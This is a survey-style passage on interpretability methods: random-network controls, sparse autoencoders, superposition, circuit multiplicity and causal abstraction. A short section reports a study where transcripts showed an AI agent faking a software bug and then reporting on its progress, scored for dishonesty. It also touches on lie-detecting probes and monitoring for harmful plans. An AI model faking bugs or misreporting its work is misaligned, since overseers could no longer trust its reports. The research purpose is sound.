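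Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders. They compared trained models from Pythia, a family of language models, with copies whose weights they had replaced by random numbers of similar size. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on both versions and had another language model describe what activates each dictionary entry. That model then used its description to judge whether the words marked in new examples were the ones that activate the entry. An entry counts as more "interpretable" the more accurate these judgements are.

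In the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only when they replaced the input with fresh noise for every word, so that repeats of a word no longer shared the same input. This suggests that random networks score well because they turn the same word into much the same numbers each time, which lets an autoencoder learn an entry that is active for "Tuesday" and little else. Such an entry is very easy to describe, but the network did not have to learn anything to produce it.

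Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each entry's activity spreads over different words. If p_i is the share of its activity that falls on word i, the spread is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The spread of words an entry responds to, measured as entropy in bits, is 0 if it responds to only one word and 3 if it responds equally to eight. This spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. Scores also separated trained from random networks better in small models than in large ones. So a high average score is poor evidence that autoencoders have found something real in a trained network, though the experiment does not show that they find nothing real there.

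Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network but randomised part of the autoencoder. In the best-performing version, each entry's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. On a test of whether one can edit a fact in the model without disturbing others, it scored 0.73 and the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.72.

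This is less damaging than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. The direction can still turn far enough to have a cosine of 0.6 with one at right angles to its starting point. By comparison, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in the model Korznikov and colleagues used, whose activations are lists of 2,304 numbers. When they fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The usual scores therefore depend partly on what an autoencoder learns, but they would not show that its directions had barely moved.

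### The dead salmon critique

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the criticism to most of the field and proposes a general test. A researcher applies a method to the trained network and then to B random versions of it. If n of the random versions give a result at least as good as the trained one, then

p = (1 + n) ÷ (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20, p can still fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test need not take much computation.

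The paper applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Presumably a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" are usually unfavourable, as long as the activations retain some trace of the words in the review. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions.

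A third experiment, which predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model, was more encouraging. The model's initial representations of the words already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and for about 38% after passing through random layers. By the end, the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had improved the predictions, though by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

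A network that fails the test may still contain the information. Part of speech is easy to read from many words before any layer has processed them, so a probe may correctly find it in every layer. That result would not show that a particular layer had computed it. Researchers can choose other controls to suit other claims, for instance by randomising a single layer or using a copy of the network from early in training.

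*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends applying statistical controls routinely, rather than treating these as faults of particular methods that better ones will correct, because many of the corrections so far have themselves been statistical controls. An explanation judged only by whether it helps with a practical task also needs a comparison, since a random network might have done just as well. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses to test later.

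Researchers still use automated scores as evidence. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.866 for a network in which few neurons are active at a time and 0.667 for an ordinary network of the same width. Guessing would give 0.5. This is good evidence that the sparse network's neurons are easier to describe, but one would also need the score of an untrained sparse network to find out how much of the 0.866 depends on what the network learned.

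## Whether the parts of a neural network stand for concepts

In most language models, a single neuron (one of the network's units) often responds to several things that seem unrelated, much as one region of the brain is active in many tasks. This complicates the idea that each neuron stands for a concept, although neurons are the obvious candidates because engineers build networks out of them. It is also easy to mistake a neuron that responds to several things for one that responds to only one.

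In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from different sources through BERT and picked out the ones that most strongly activated a chosen neuron in its last layer. For neuron 221, the pattern in the top sentences depended on the source. Those from the website Quora were questions about what particular songs meant, those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels were about somebody taking something out of a coat or a briefcase.

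Two people then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the ten were a neuron's strongest or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. The patterns depended on the source of the sentences, though, and across four sources each neuron had on average 2.5 different ones. Random directions did just as well as neurons. (A direction is a way of weighting all the neurons together, such as one part of the first to two parts of the second.)

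This happens partly because BERT's activations for sentences from the same source lie close together, and within each source similar sentences are neighbours. So the sentences furthest along any direction will resemble one another, whatever the direction means. The ten most northerly towns in France have a lot in common, as do the ten most northerly in Spain, but "north" does not mean what either group shares. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some steadier relationships. Among the Quora questions, for example, the word "quick" became rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. A researcher who checks several kinds of text, and the whole range of activations instead of only the top ten, is less likely to be misled.

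### Superposition

A popular explanation for why training produces neurons with several meanings is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. Nelson Elhage and colleagues developed this explanation in 2022 by studying very small networks.

Suppose that a layer has only two neurons but has to keep track of three features of a text: whether it is about football, whether it is in French and whether it mentions money. Each feature can have an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two of them:

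football: (1, 0)

French: (−0.5, 0.87)

money: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, which means multiplying them number by number and adding the results. The dot product of the football and French directions is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other two pairs also give −0.5, so reading one feature picks up something from any other feature that is active.

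If a text is about football and has neither of the other features, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network can correct the last two by replacing negative numbers with zero. But if the text is about football and in French, the activation is the sum of their two arrows, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. If all three features are present, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were.

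The scheme therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each of the three features occurs independently in 1% of texts, a text about football has at least one of the other two only about 2% of the time, compared with 75% if each occurs in half of all texts.

The example also shows how a neuron can have several meanings. The first neuron's activation is 1 for football and −0.5 for either of the others. The second neuron doesn't respond to football, and its activation changes in opposite directions for French and money. Neither neuron stands for a single feature, although each feature has its own direction.

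Larger layers have much more room for features. In a layer of 768 neurons, like BERT's, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.04, positive or negative. If 20 other features are active at full strength, their overlaps mostly cancel, and the reading of a given feature is typically off by about 0.16. With 400 active, the typical error is 0.72, which makes the reading nearly useless.

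Experimenters can see superposition directly in very small networks because they chose the features themselves. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so superposition in large models is still a hypothesis.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for directions

If the hypothesis is right, researchers have to find the directions without knowing the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this in two steps. The encoder takes an activation x, a list of n numbers, and gives each entry in its dictionary a strength:

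f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc and b_enc are weights and offsets that training adjusts, and σ replaces negative results with zero. (The TopK design instead keeps only the k largest.) The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has numbers. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the entries' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry. Training reduces the loss

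L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty for using many entries, often the sum of the strengths, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose that the autoencoder in the two-neuron example has learned the three correct directions. For a text in French, it gives the French entry a strength of 1, the others 0, and rebuilds the activation perfectly. The sum of the strengths is 1. A dictionary whose entries point along the two neurons, forwards and backwards, could rebuild the activation too, but it would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. The penalty therefore favours the correct dictionary. (Training keeps every direction at length 1, since the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making directions longer and strengths smaller.)

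Training supplies no labels, so researchers or another language model describe each entry from the texts that activate it most. Researchers can then test the description by changing the entry's strength. To change it from f to c, they add (c − f) times the entry's direction to the activation and let the later layers run. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the entry has something to do with the bridge, but weaker evidence about what the entry does at the strengths the network produces without intervention.

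### Different dictionaries from the same network

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write that many researchers had hoped these entries would be unique (there is only one correct list), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (no entry divides into smaller ones).

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether training produces the same features each time when only the random starting numbers change. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 entries on the same activations, in the same order, from a small Pythia model. They then matched each entry in one with an entry in the other, maximising the average similarity of their directions. A pair counted as shared if the encoder and decoder both gave that pairing, each with a cosine similarity of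 at least 0.7. Only 42% of the entries were shared. For two autoencoders with 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the entries in a run matched nothing in the other eight.

Shared entries had better descriptions on average, but many of the unmatched entries still had a clear meaning. One unmatched entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1.

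The runs may disagree because the dictionaries are too small. If a network has a million features and a dictionary has room for 131,000, two runs could both find real features and still have few in common. We would then expect the rarest features to cause most of the disagreement. The entries that were least often active did tend to appear in only one run, but many unmatched entries were active more often than entries that every run found.

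Training may also cause dictionaries to disagree. In the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, most autoencoders failed to recover directions that the experimenters had put into the data, so two dictionaries could disagree even if the network had definite features. Agreement between runs would not prove that a dictionary is right. TopK performed best in those tests, but Paulo and Belrose found that its dictionaries differed more between runs than those of older designs that penalise the sum of the strengths.

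Or the network may not divide into directions at all. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. An autoencoder can describe a circle only with separate directions. If several sets of directions describe the circle about equally well, different runs may produce different sets, and none would be the correct one.

The entries an autoencoder learns depend on the size of its dictionary too. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. When an added entry improved the reconstruction, it supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary had nothing close to it. Other added entries made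 the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information, which was then counted twice.

Some of these overlapping entries were more specific versions of a broader one. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had reported such splitting in 2023. One of their entries responded to base64, a way of writing computer data with ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, that entry split into three, including one for digits and one for letters.

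Other entries in the larger dictionaries seemed to combine several entries from a smaller one. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can cover them with six entries, but a large one may learn nine entries for the combinations, such as "blue square". The penalty favours these combinations. Suppose that "blue" and "square" have directions at right angles and both are present with strength 1. Two separate entries give a penalty of 2, while one entry that points halfway between them gives a penalty of only 1.41. A dictionary with enough room will therefore tend to learn the combinations, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

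Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real dictionary by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of the first. It broke down the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words that begin with E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, another model picked the correct entry from five options 73% of the time. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein entry may also contain something specific to Einstein. An entry with parts could also still be a natural unit, as a cell is. Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

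### Whether there has to be one right dictionary

Williams and colleagues argue that these results are a problem only if we assume that a network has one true decomposition. They think researchers should judge a dictionary by how well it helps explain, predict and change what a network does, as biologists do when deciding whether to study cells or molecules. Different purposes may call for different dictionaries. Leask and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion, that researchers should try dictionaries of several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

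This is convincing about size. Someone who wants to know whether a model has recognised a chemistry question may need one entry for chemistry, while someone who wants to know which element the question is about needs one for each element. It is less convincing about the random starting point. Two runs of the same size serve the same purpose at the same level of detail, so the difference between them does not reflect anybody's interests. That is a reason to suspect the method, as it would be if two anatomists with the same aims listed different organs because of a coin toss.

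A pluralist can reply that both dictionaries may still give equally good predictions, just as we can describe the same walk in miles north and east or in compass bearings and distances. This defends the predictions well, but the pluralist must then give up the claim that the entries are *the* concepts the network has, because the list is now partly our choice.

Some uses of a dictionary also depend on its being complete, because a partial dictionary is much better for showing that a feature is present than for showing that it is absent. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing every feature in a model to confirm, for example, that it will never lie. If more than half of the entries change from one run to the next, the absence of an entry for lying is little evidence that the model will never lie.

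Being able to control a network's behaviour by changing a part of it is also not enough to show that the part stands for a concept. Korznikov and colleagues could edit facts about as well with a partly random dictionary of features as with an ordinary one.

### Decoding, use and representation

A researcher may be able to tell from a model's activations whether a text is in Spanish, but the model might not use the part of the activations that she reads this from. Similarly, you can tell from the wear on a piano's keys what sort of music its owner plays, although the piano doesn't use this information. To show that the model uses that part of the activations, the researcher has to change it and see whether the output changes as it should if the text were in a different language.

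Williams and colleagues describe a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so to guide appropriate behaviour. On this account, a component that the network uses is not necessarily a representation. They recommend distinguishing a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in the activations, from its content, such as "Spanish", because researchers often call both "features". A representation can usually also be wrong. If a direction becomes active for dogs and for some foxes at dusk, it could represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or represent "dog or fox at dusk" and never be mistaken. A list of what activates the direction is not enough to determine which interpretation is correct.

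The distinction matters for claims about what language models believe. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that such classifiers failed on new kinds of statement, and that information counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour that fits its content. Williams and colleagues report that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better sets of statements and intervened on directions in the model's activations to test whether the model used those directions.

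### Directions for words a model could say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested the use of representations in much more detail. They studied Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They calculated a direction for each token (a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary) instead of training a dictionary.

Imagine nudging an activation in a middle layer. The nudge alters the activations in the final layer, at that point in the text and at later ones, and derivatives tell us by how much. Averaged over 1,000 texts, they form a table of numbers called a Jacobian:

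J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation in the middle layer and h_final is the activation in the final layer. The model's last step turns h_final into a score for every token. Combining that step with J gives, for each token, the direction of change in h that raises its score fastest on average. The average matters because a change to h might make the model output "spider" in one text for reasons peculiar to that text.

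In one test of these directions, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but its direction was active in the middle layers. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions with an unstated step like this, such a swap produced the answer that fitted the new step 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

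Swapping the unspoken animal took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out how many legs it has. If the "spider" direction simply contained a little of "8", both swaps should have taken effect in the same layers.

The researchers also measured how the model's activations differed when a user asked about one concept rather than others. They split this difference into a part that can be built from 16 of these word directions and a remainder. The word-direction part made up only 6–7% of the variance. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and they tried to change its choice by swapping one part or the other for that of a new item. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the word-direction part put the new item among the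 model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

Part of this advantage is built in, because the method selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The questions with an unspoken step are a better test. On 90 of them, swapping the part made from word directions changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant word directions at their normal values, the rate for the remainder fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore come from later layers turning it back into word directions.

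Their experiment with Spanish shows most clearly that a model does not always use the information researchers can decode from it. The model was given one of eight passages, and the researchers could decode the name of the passage's language from its activations about equally often in four tasks. When the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the activations changed its answers to "French" and "Victor Hugo". After the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. It must have used information about the language in those two tasks too, but not the copy that the researchers could decode and change.

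A model can rely on a concept that does not appear among its active word directions. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared among these directions. When it was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these directions would be enough to detect a harmful plan, because a well-practised plan might not involve them.

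### How far the results support the defence

The experiments support the view that a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. The word directions overlap, so many different sums of them can give the same activation, and the limit on how many to use is partly arbitrary. In some layers, certain autoencoder entries had a stronger effect on the next layer than the word directions did. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that their directions only approximate the ones the model uses.

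They also made a prediction that a convenient but meaningless list would have been unlikely to yield. If silent reasoning uses directions for words that the model might say, then training the model in what to say when asked to reflect should also change what it does when it isn't asked. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during various tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on suitable reflections. They then tested it on transcripts in which an AI agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its progress. The average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but had no effect on the untrained model. On a second test, the training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing such directions raised it only to 0.23, so other changes must have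 contributed.

The evidence that the directions represent something is better than for most autoencoder entries, because the same direction works in several tasks. Swapping the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. This is the kind of functional role that we would expect a concept of France to have. The directions are also more than tendencies to produce particular English words. When a question in Chinese asked for the opposite of "small", swapping the direction for the English word "big" with the one for "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". In the spider experiment, the model made something like a mistake, because it answered as if the animal were an ant although the question still described one that spins webs.

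But the swaps often failed. They produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. The method also covers only concepts with a one-token name, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It shows which concepts are active but not how the model relates them, and some readouts made no sense to the researchers. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights are not public, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

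## When several internal mechanisms explain the same behaviour

Exclusive-or is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden units (units between the inputs and the output) can compute it in at least two ways if each unit in the network gives 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

Network A computes "x1 or x2" and subtracts "x1 and x2":

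h1 = 1 if x1 + x2 > 0.5

h2 = 1 if x1 + x2 > 1.5

output = 1 if h1 − h2 > 0.5

Network B adds "x1 without x2" to "x2 without x1":

h1 = 1 if x1 − x2 > 0.5

h2 = 1 if x2 − x1 > 0.5

output = 1 if h1 + h2 > 0.5

| x1, x2 | Output of A | Output of B | A with h2 set to 0 | B with h2 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

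The two networks give the same output for all four possible inputs, so no further test of behaviour could distinguish them. Setting h2 to 0 does distinguish them, because A then computes "x1 or x2" and B computes "x1 without x2". But someone who tried only the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 0 after this intervention would see no difference.

Networks A and B have different mechanisms, and a researcher may need to find out which kind of network she has. Interventions help a great deal with this. They help less with a separate problem, which arises if several explanations of one network all pass the tests researchers apply.

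### Networks that behave alike and work differently

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks with six hidden units each. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries its activations forward to the next. The task was a longer version of exclusive-or, in which the networks had to report after every digit of a string of zeros and ones whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 always answered correctly.

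The researchers used interchange interventions to find out which units carried the running answer. In these, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs and copies some activations from the second run into the first. Suppose the network has read 100, which has an odd number of ones, and in a separate run has read 110, which has an even number. The experimenter copies the activations of two units from the second run into the first, then lets the first run continue with 010. Without the copying, the final answer would be "even". If the two units carry the running answer, the copying should change it to "odd".

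He and his colleagues tried this with every set of units and all 512 combinations of three-digit strings. Ten of the networks had a set of two units that gave the expected answer more than 90% of the time. Nineteen networks needed three units, and one needed four.

They found similar variation in language models. The task, called indirect object identification, was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. By the same 90% standard, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer, while five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random seed, needed two. By a 95% standard, some of those five needed two heads and others three. All six models were right on about 99% of the sentences.

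A different number of components need not mean a different algorithm. Two networks could keep the same running answer, with one spreading it over two units and the other over three. The count also depends on the chosen threshold. With a threshold of 90%, one recurrent network went from needing four units to needing three during training because its best set of three had moved from just below the threshold to just above it.

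Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare two networks' algorithms more directly, without having to identify the algorithms. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task, then test whether a network's activations are more like those of its own variants than like those of the other network. The similarity score is 1 if its own variants are closer only half of the time, and 0 if they always are.

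They tested the method on networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. Each network checked whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

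On indirect object identification, similarity scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. It is fairly good evidence that language models can do the same task by different algorithms, and there is no doubt here that the ability is the same, as there is with memory in bees and rats. But the method measures similarity between activations, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why two of the Pythia models were so similar to a GPT-2 model.

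He and colleagues describe another pair of networks that have the same input-output law but are built very differently. In the first, each of four units receives input from the other three and signals, with some errors, whether an odd number of them are on. In the second, the units form a chain, and each copies the one before it correctly 69.7% of the time. In either network, if an experimenter sets the first unit and reads the output two steps later, the output matches the input about 58% of the time.

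Yet the first network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole rather than as separate parts, and the chain has none. According to integrated information theory, which is controversial, consciousness consists in this quantity. Someone who believed the theory could never tell from this behaviour which network was conscious. But if she recorded one unit in the middle, she could expect to reach odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

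### What it costs to establish a claim about a mechanism

How many interventions a claim requires depends on how close it is to being false. Let α be the risk of error that we accept, and let D be the average amount of information that one trial provides against the nearest mechanism on which the claim would be false. He and colleagues prove that the average number of trials, N, must be at least

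N = ln(1/α) / D

Suppose the claim is that copying a certain pair of heads works more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 95%. Then D is about 0.0167, and with a 5% risk of error we need at least about 180 interventions. If the true rate is 92.5%, we need about 800. Halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed.

Researchers usually test a circuit on a batch of prompts and report the result as it stands. With batches of 100 prompts, claims that were false by half a percentage point passed this test 38% of the time. He and colleagues instead wrote down 223 claims about seven language models, and the expected cost of each claim, before testing them. The models had 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, and every claim had the form "at most k heads are enough to carry the answer". They certified 220 of the claims, and for 89% of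 these the cost fell in the predicted range.

This is much more rigorous, but the claims are modest. "At most two heads are enough" is true if any pair works, so several different pairs could satisfy it. He and colleagues also certified that one model needs exactly two heads to recall a country's capital, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family need exactly three. Even an exact count of the heads that carry the answer doesn't show how the model computes it.

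### Many explanations of one small network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data would single out one set of parameter values. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of networks. An explanation is identifiable if only one algorithm, in one place in the network, meets the researchers' chosen standards.

To test this, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough to check nearly everything, and they searched in two ways.

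The first way starts from circuits. Méloux and colleagues deleted every possible combination of the network's parts and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer for every input. Then they tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. A neuron can often be read as more than one gate, because its activation takes more than two values. If its activation is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four inputs, counting everything above 0.5 as true gives "or", and counting everything above 1.5 as true gives "and". They accepted a reading of a neuron only if it was consistent with their readings of the neurons that feed into that neuron. They still found an average of 535.8 acceptable readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

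The second way is to start from an algorithm and look for neurons that carry its intermediate steps. The network was deep enough to compute exclusive-or by any of 56 logical formulas. Méloux and colleagues tested two of these, and accepted a match only if interchange interventions on the neurons always had the effect the formula predicts. Both formulas could be matched to neurons in the network, in a total of 159 ways.

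The 45,543 readings are less alarming than they look, because the search that found them didn't intervene on the neurons whose function it was meant to identify. Many might fail a test as simple as setting h2 to 0. The 159 matches are more serious, since they all passed a test with interventions and covered only two of the 56 formulas. An unreliable search can explain why two sparse autoencoders learn different dictionaries from different seeds, but it can't explain these matches, because the researchers went through the candidates one by one.

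Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The second method found exactly one match in fewer than 2% of the networks. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. But networks that computed several logic gates at once had fewer explanations than those that computed one, at least up to four gates.

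If all 159 matches let us predict and control the network equally well, we could use whichever is most convenient, as with rival dictionaries of features. But they give the same predictions only for the interventions that the researchers tried. Two matches that place the same step in different neurons may well give different predictions about what happens if we set one of those neurons to a value it never normally takes, or train the network further. An engineer who wants to repair a fault by changing one neuron also has to know which neuron to change.

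### Whether rival circuits in language models are interchangeable

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. Two studies from 2026 did this and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models. A model that has seen a sequence such as A B C D and later sees A B C should continue with D. In some runs the researchers used tokens that were rare in the training data, and in others they used common ones. They extracted 75 circuits with a program that repeatedly removes the connections that matter least.

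The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only in the circuits for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, so these differences don't show that the models copy rare tokens by a special mechanism. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of their performance. Repeated runs with the same kind of token also produced different circuits that did the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare this to degeneracy in biology.

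They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from memory, depending on a cue. The tests found the difference in the six models that demonstrably used different components for these two rules. The tests could still have missed an advantage of less than one or two percentage points, or a difference between features inside a single component.

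Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would report the same thing about a model. The question also matters legally because the EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems. Mahale extracted circuits for indirect object identification from GPT-2 small while varying seven choices that analysts make, such as how to switch off a component and how to score the result. Every option came from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

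The median pair of these circuits shared 4% of their connections. Mahale turned each circuit into a short standard statement of its size and where in the model it was, and two randomly chosen statements differed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. If we compare only the stated locations, and only for circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differ.

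These circuits agreed in their behaviour only about 60% of the time, hardly more than expected by chance. Two circuits that each reproduced the model's answers on 95% of prompts would have to agree with each other on at least 90%, so many of Mahale's circuits were presumably poor copies of the model. A third of the circuits kept only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections.

The two studies therefore seem compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept their method fixed and found that most of the differences between their circuits were irrelevant. Mahale varied the method and found that several accepted methods pick out circuits that differ even in their behaviour. So a difference between two circuits is weak evidence that the model has two mechanisms, and a single circuit is weak evidence of where its mechanism is. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit's accuracy can appear up to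 85 percentage points higher when it is scored with all the outgoing connections of every component in it instead of only the selected ones.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied smaller groups of neurons and could test them completely. The model answered questions that required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to his enemy, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those they have when the model is asked only for the first step. This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer ("Simba") to the final answer ("Scar").

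Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in one model, and eight in another. The whole group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was much more frequent when the model had been unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the data.

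These subsets look more like parts of one mechanism spread over many neurons than like rival mechanisms. Their effects mostly added up, so when the right answer had only a small lead, many different groups of neurons could overturn it. Similarly, several members of an almost evenly split committee could each change its decision, even though they all vote under the same procedure.

### Causal abstraction

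To claim that a network runs a particular algorithm, one needs a standard for when the two match. The standard most researchers now use is causal abstraction, which requires them to respond to interventions in the same way. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the algorithm. L_i is the network after an intervention i, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

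We can try this on network A. Suppose we match h1 with "x1 or x2" and h2 with "x1 and x2". We run the network on 1, 1 but replace h2's value with the one it has for 1, 0, which is 0. We would predict an output of 1, because "or" is true and "and" is now false, and the network does output 1. If we had matched A's units with the steps of B's algorithm, we would have predicted 0, because neither input is then true without the other. The network outputs 1, so that match fails the test.

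*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a larger network, also built by hand to follow a known algorithm. The network takes two pairs of objects and judges whether they match, meaning that the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both pairs. Two circles match two stars, and a circle with a square matches a star with a moon. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. If a network is trained on this task instead of built by hand, its weights don't show whether it follows the algorithm.

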